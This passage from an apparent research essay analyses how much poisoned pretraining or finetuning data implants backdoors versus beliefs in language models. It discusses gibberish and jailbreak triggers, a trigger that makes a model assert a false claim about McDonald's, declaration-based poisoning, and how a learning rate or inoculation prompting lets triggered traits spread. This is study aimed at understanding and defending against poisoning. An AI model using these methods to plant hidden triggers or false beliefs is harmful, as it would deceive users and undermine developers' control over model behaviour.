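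Poisoned models of every size favoured the planted answers more than clean models did, for both facts and products. Judging by the scale of the published charts, no increase exceeded about 25 percentage points. The toy model predicts a larger shift for printers, on which opinions vary, than for mountains. Zhang and colleagues describe a consistent bias in both cases and do not contrast them.

The doses can be compared more closely, though the researchers do not do this. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, a rate of 0.1% is 100 million tokens. They apparently planted all 100 comparisons in the same models, so each got about a million tokens. For the denial-of-service backdoor, they also tested lower rates, down to 0.0001%. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. At 0.001%, which is also a million tokens, the effect was still clear after post-training.

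A million tokens implanted one gibberish backdoor with a clear and lasting effect, while roughly a million tokens per claim moved a choice between two answers by 25 points at most. This supports the view that beliefs take more data to implant, but the comparison has several weaknesses. Clean models already preferred some of the wrong answers, which left less room for an increase. Each claim had only 40 different conversations behind it, repeated many times, and earlier results suggest that this is a poor way to implant an implausible claim. The researchers also tested beliefs at only one rate, so a tenth of that rate might have produced almost the same shift.

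The evidence on lower doses comes from the planted forum comments described earlier. Their effect grew gradually with their share of the training data, which is what we would expect if poisoned text competes with other text on the subject.

The failed jailbreak shows that a trigger alone doesn't let a model learn a behaviour from few documents. The models never learned this backdoor properly and often became incoherent when the trigger appeared, so safety training was not what removed it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that answering a harmful request coherently takes more examples to learn than writing gibberish does. Some of the gap between 250 documents and the larger numbers for beliefs may therefore exist because gibberish is so easy to learn, and that part would also appear between a gibberish backdoor and a harder one.

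### Cases between a backdoor and a belief

A backdoor trigger can make a model assert a false claim. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) describes finetuning models to assert, when a trigger is present, that McDonald's is a famous AI company. With 100 poisoned examples, a tenth of the finetuning data, the attack succeeded on 95% of triggered prompts for Llama 3.1, 100% for Mistral and 44% for Qwen2.5.

The claim is absurd, and all three models must have been trained on a great deal of text about McDonald's. But none of that text followed this trigger, so the parts that contradicted the claim hardly applied. It seems that a few examples can make a model assert a falsehood, but that more are needed to make it do so without a special cue. The three models learned to produce a sentence on cue, which by the definitions used earlier is a backdoor with a false statement as its payload. The result is therefore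 not evidence that 100 examples implant a belief.

A backdoor can also be taught through something like a belief. Most poisoned documents demonstrate the behaviour by showing it after the trigger. Hu and colleagues also wrote documents that only describe the rule linking the two, in ordinary prose, as if recording how a system normally works. They call this declaration-based poisoning, and modelled it on SDF. To act on such a document, a model has to produce behaviour that the document describes but doesn't demonstrate.

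In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses a fact from training that appears nowhere in its context. Berglund and colleagues studied this in 2023 with descriptions of invented chatbots. After training on text about a chatbot that replies in German, a model could reply in German when asked to play that chatbot, though no training example had shown such a reply. The practical tasks used to test implanted claims require the same ability.

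Hu and colleagues found that description worked much better than demonstration. With poison at 0.1% of the corpus and the more effective type of trigger, their largest agent had a success rate of 92.7% after being taught by description and 3.2% after demonstration. That trigger was a category of ordinary text rather than a fixed string, and the backdoor worked equally well on members of the category that were not in the poisoned documents. The researchers think later training can overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but leaves a stated rule uncorrected. They mainly measured what the agents did, so calling the rule a belief is an interpretation.

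If the rule counts as a belief, it is one that ordinary documents don't contradict, because both the rule and its trigger are invented. The toy model therefore gives 0.9996 for 2,500 documents, but with the less effective trigger, that many documents almost never produced the behaviour. A large number of documents and a lack of contrary text were not enough in this case, though the agents might have done better if asked about the rule directly than they did when tested on their actions. Model size also mattered. With the more effective trigger at 0.1%, success rose from 13.1% to 51.9% to 92.7% across the three sizes.

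In other experiments, whether a belief stayed tied to its trigger depended on the learning rate. Sutradhar and Roger put a claim inside a tag at the start of each training document, aiming to train a model that believed the claim only when the tag contained it. All three learning rates they compared produced the same level of belief with the tag within 64 updates. At the lowest rate, belief without the tag stayed where it had been before training, but at two and four times that rate, the model came to believe the claim without the tag too.

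The documents were the same each time, so whether the claim stayed conditional depended only on a training setting. Someone planting documents on the web has no control over that setting. Sutradhar and Roger treated the claim's spread beyond its condition as a fault and used the lowest rate from then on, so they did not measure how many documents it took to implant the unconditional belief.

Behaviours other than claims also spread in this way. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, studied a method called inoculation prompting. Suppose a developer wants a model to write in French, but the only available training examples are in French and in capital letters. The developer adds an instruction to write in capitals to every example, hoping that the model will learn to use capitals only when instructed to, and French all the time. The instruction then works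 as a trigger. In practice, the unwanted trait often appears under prompts that don't ask for it.

The remedy was to include examples showing the model when not to produce the behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues took a small set of clean examples, 5% of the data, and repeated them, each under one of many unrelated prompts, until they made up a quarter of the training. Unwanted behaviour under other prompts fell in all six of their setups. The benign examples of Pallakonda and colleagues had served the same purpose, as the rest of the corpus does in pretraining. When a claim has no trigger, the rest of the corpus either ignores it or argues against it.

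In a further experiment, Dymkiewicz and colleagues contradicted a trigger by keeping the instruction that asks for the unwanted trait but replacing up to half of the responses that followed it with clean ones. The trait weakened roughly in proportion, appearing about half as strongly when half of the responses were replaced. This is close to the test that was missing from the earlier backdoor experiments, and the result matches the prediction of q = N / (N + k). Halving the number of poisoned examples could have weakened the trait by itself, though that loss should barely affect a backdoor with many more examples than it needs. The experiment also concerned traits such as capital letters and flattery, learned in finetuning, so it shows only that the principle can hold.

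If it holds in pretraining too, 250 documents would not be enough for a backdoor whose trigger is a common word. Every ordinary document containing that word would train the model against the backdoor, just as every sound recipe trains it against 450°F. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was ordinary-looking text, but probably of a kind that seldom appears on the web, so it doesn't test this prediction.
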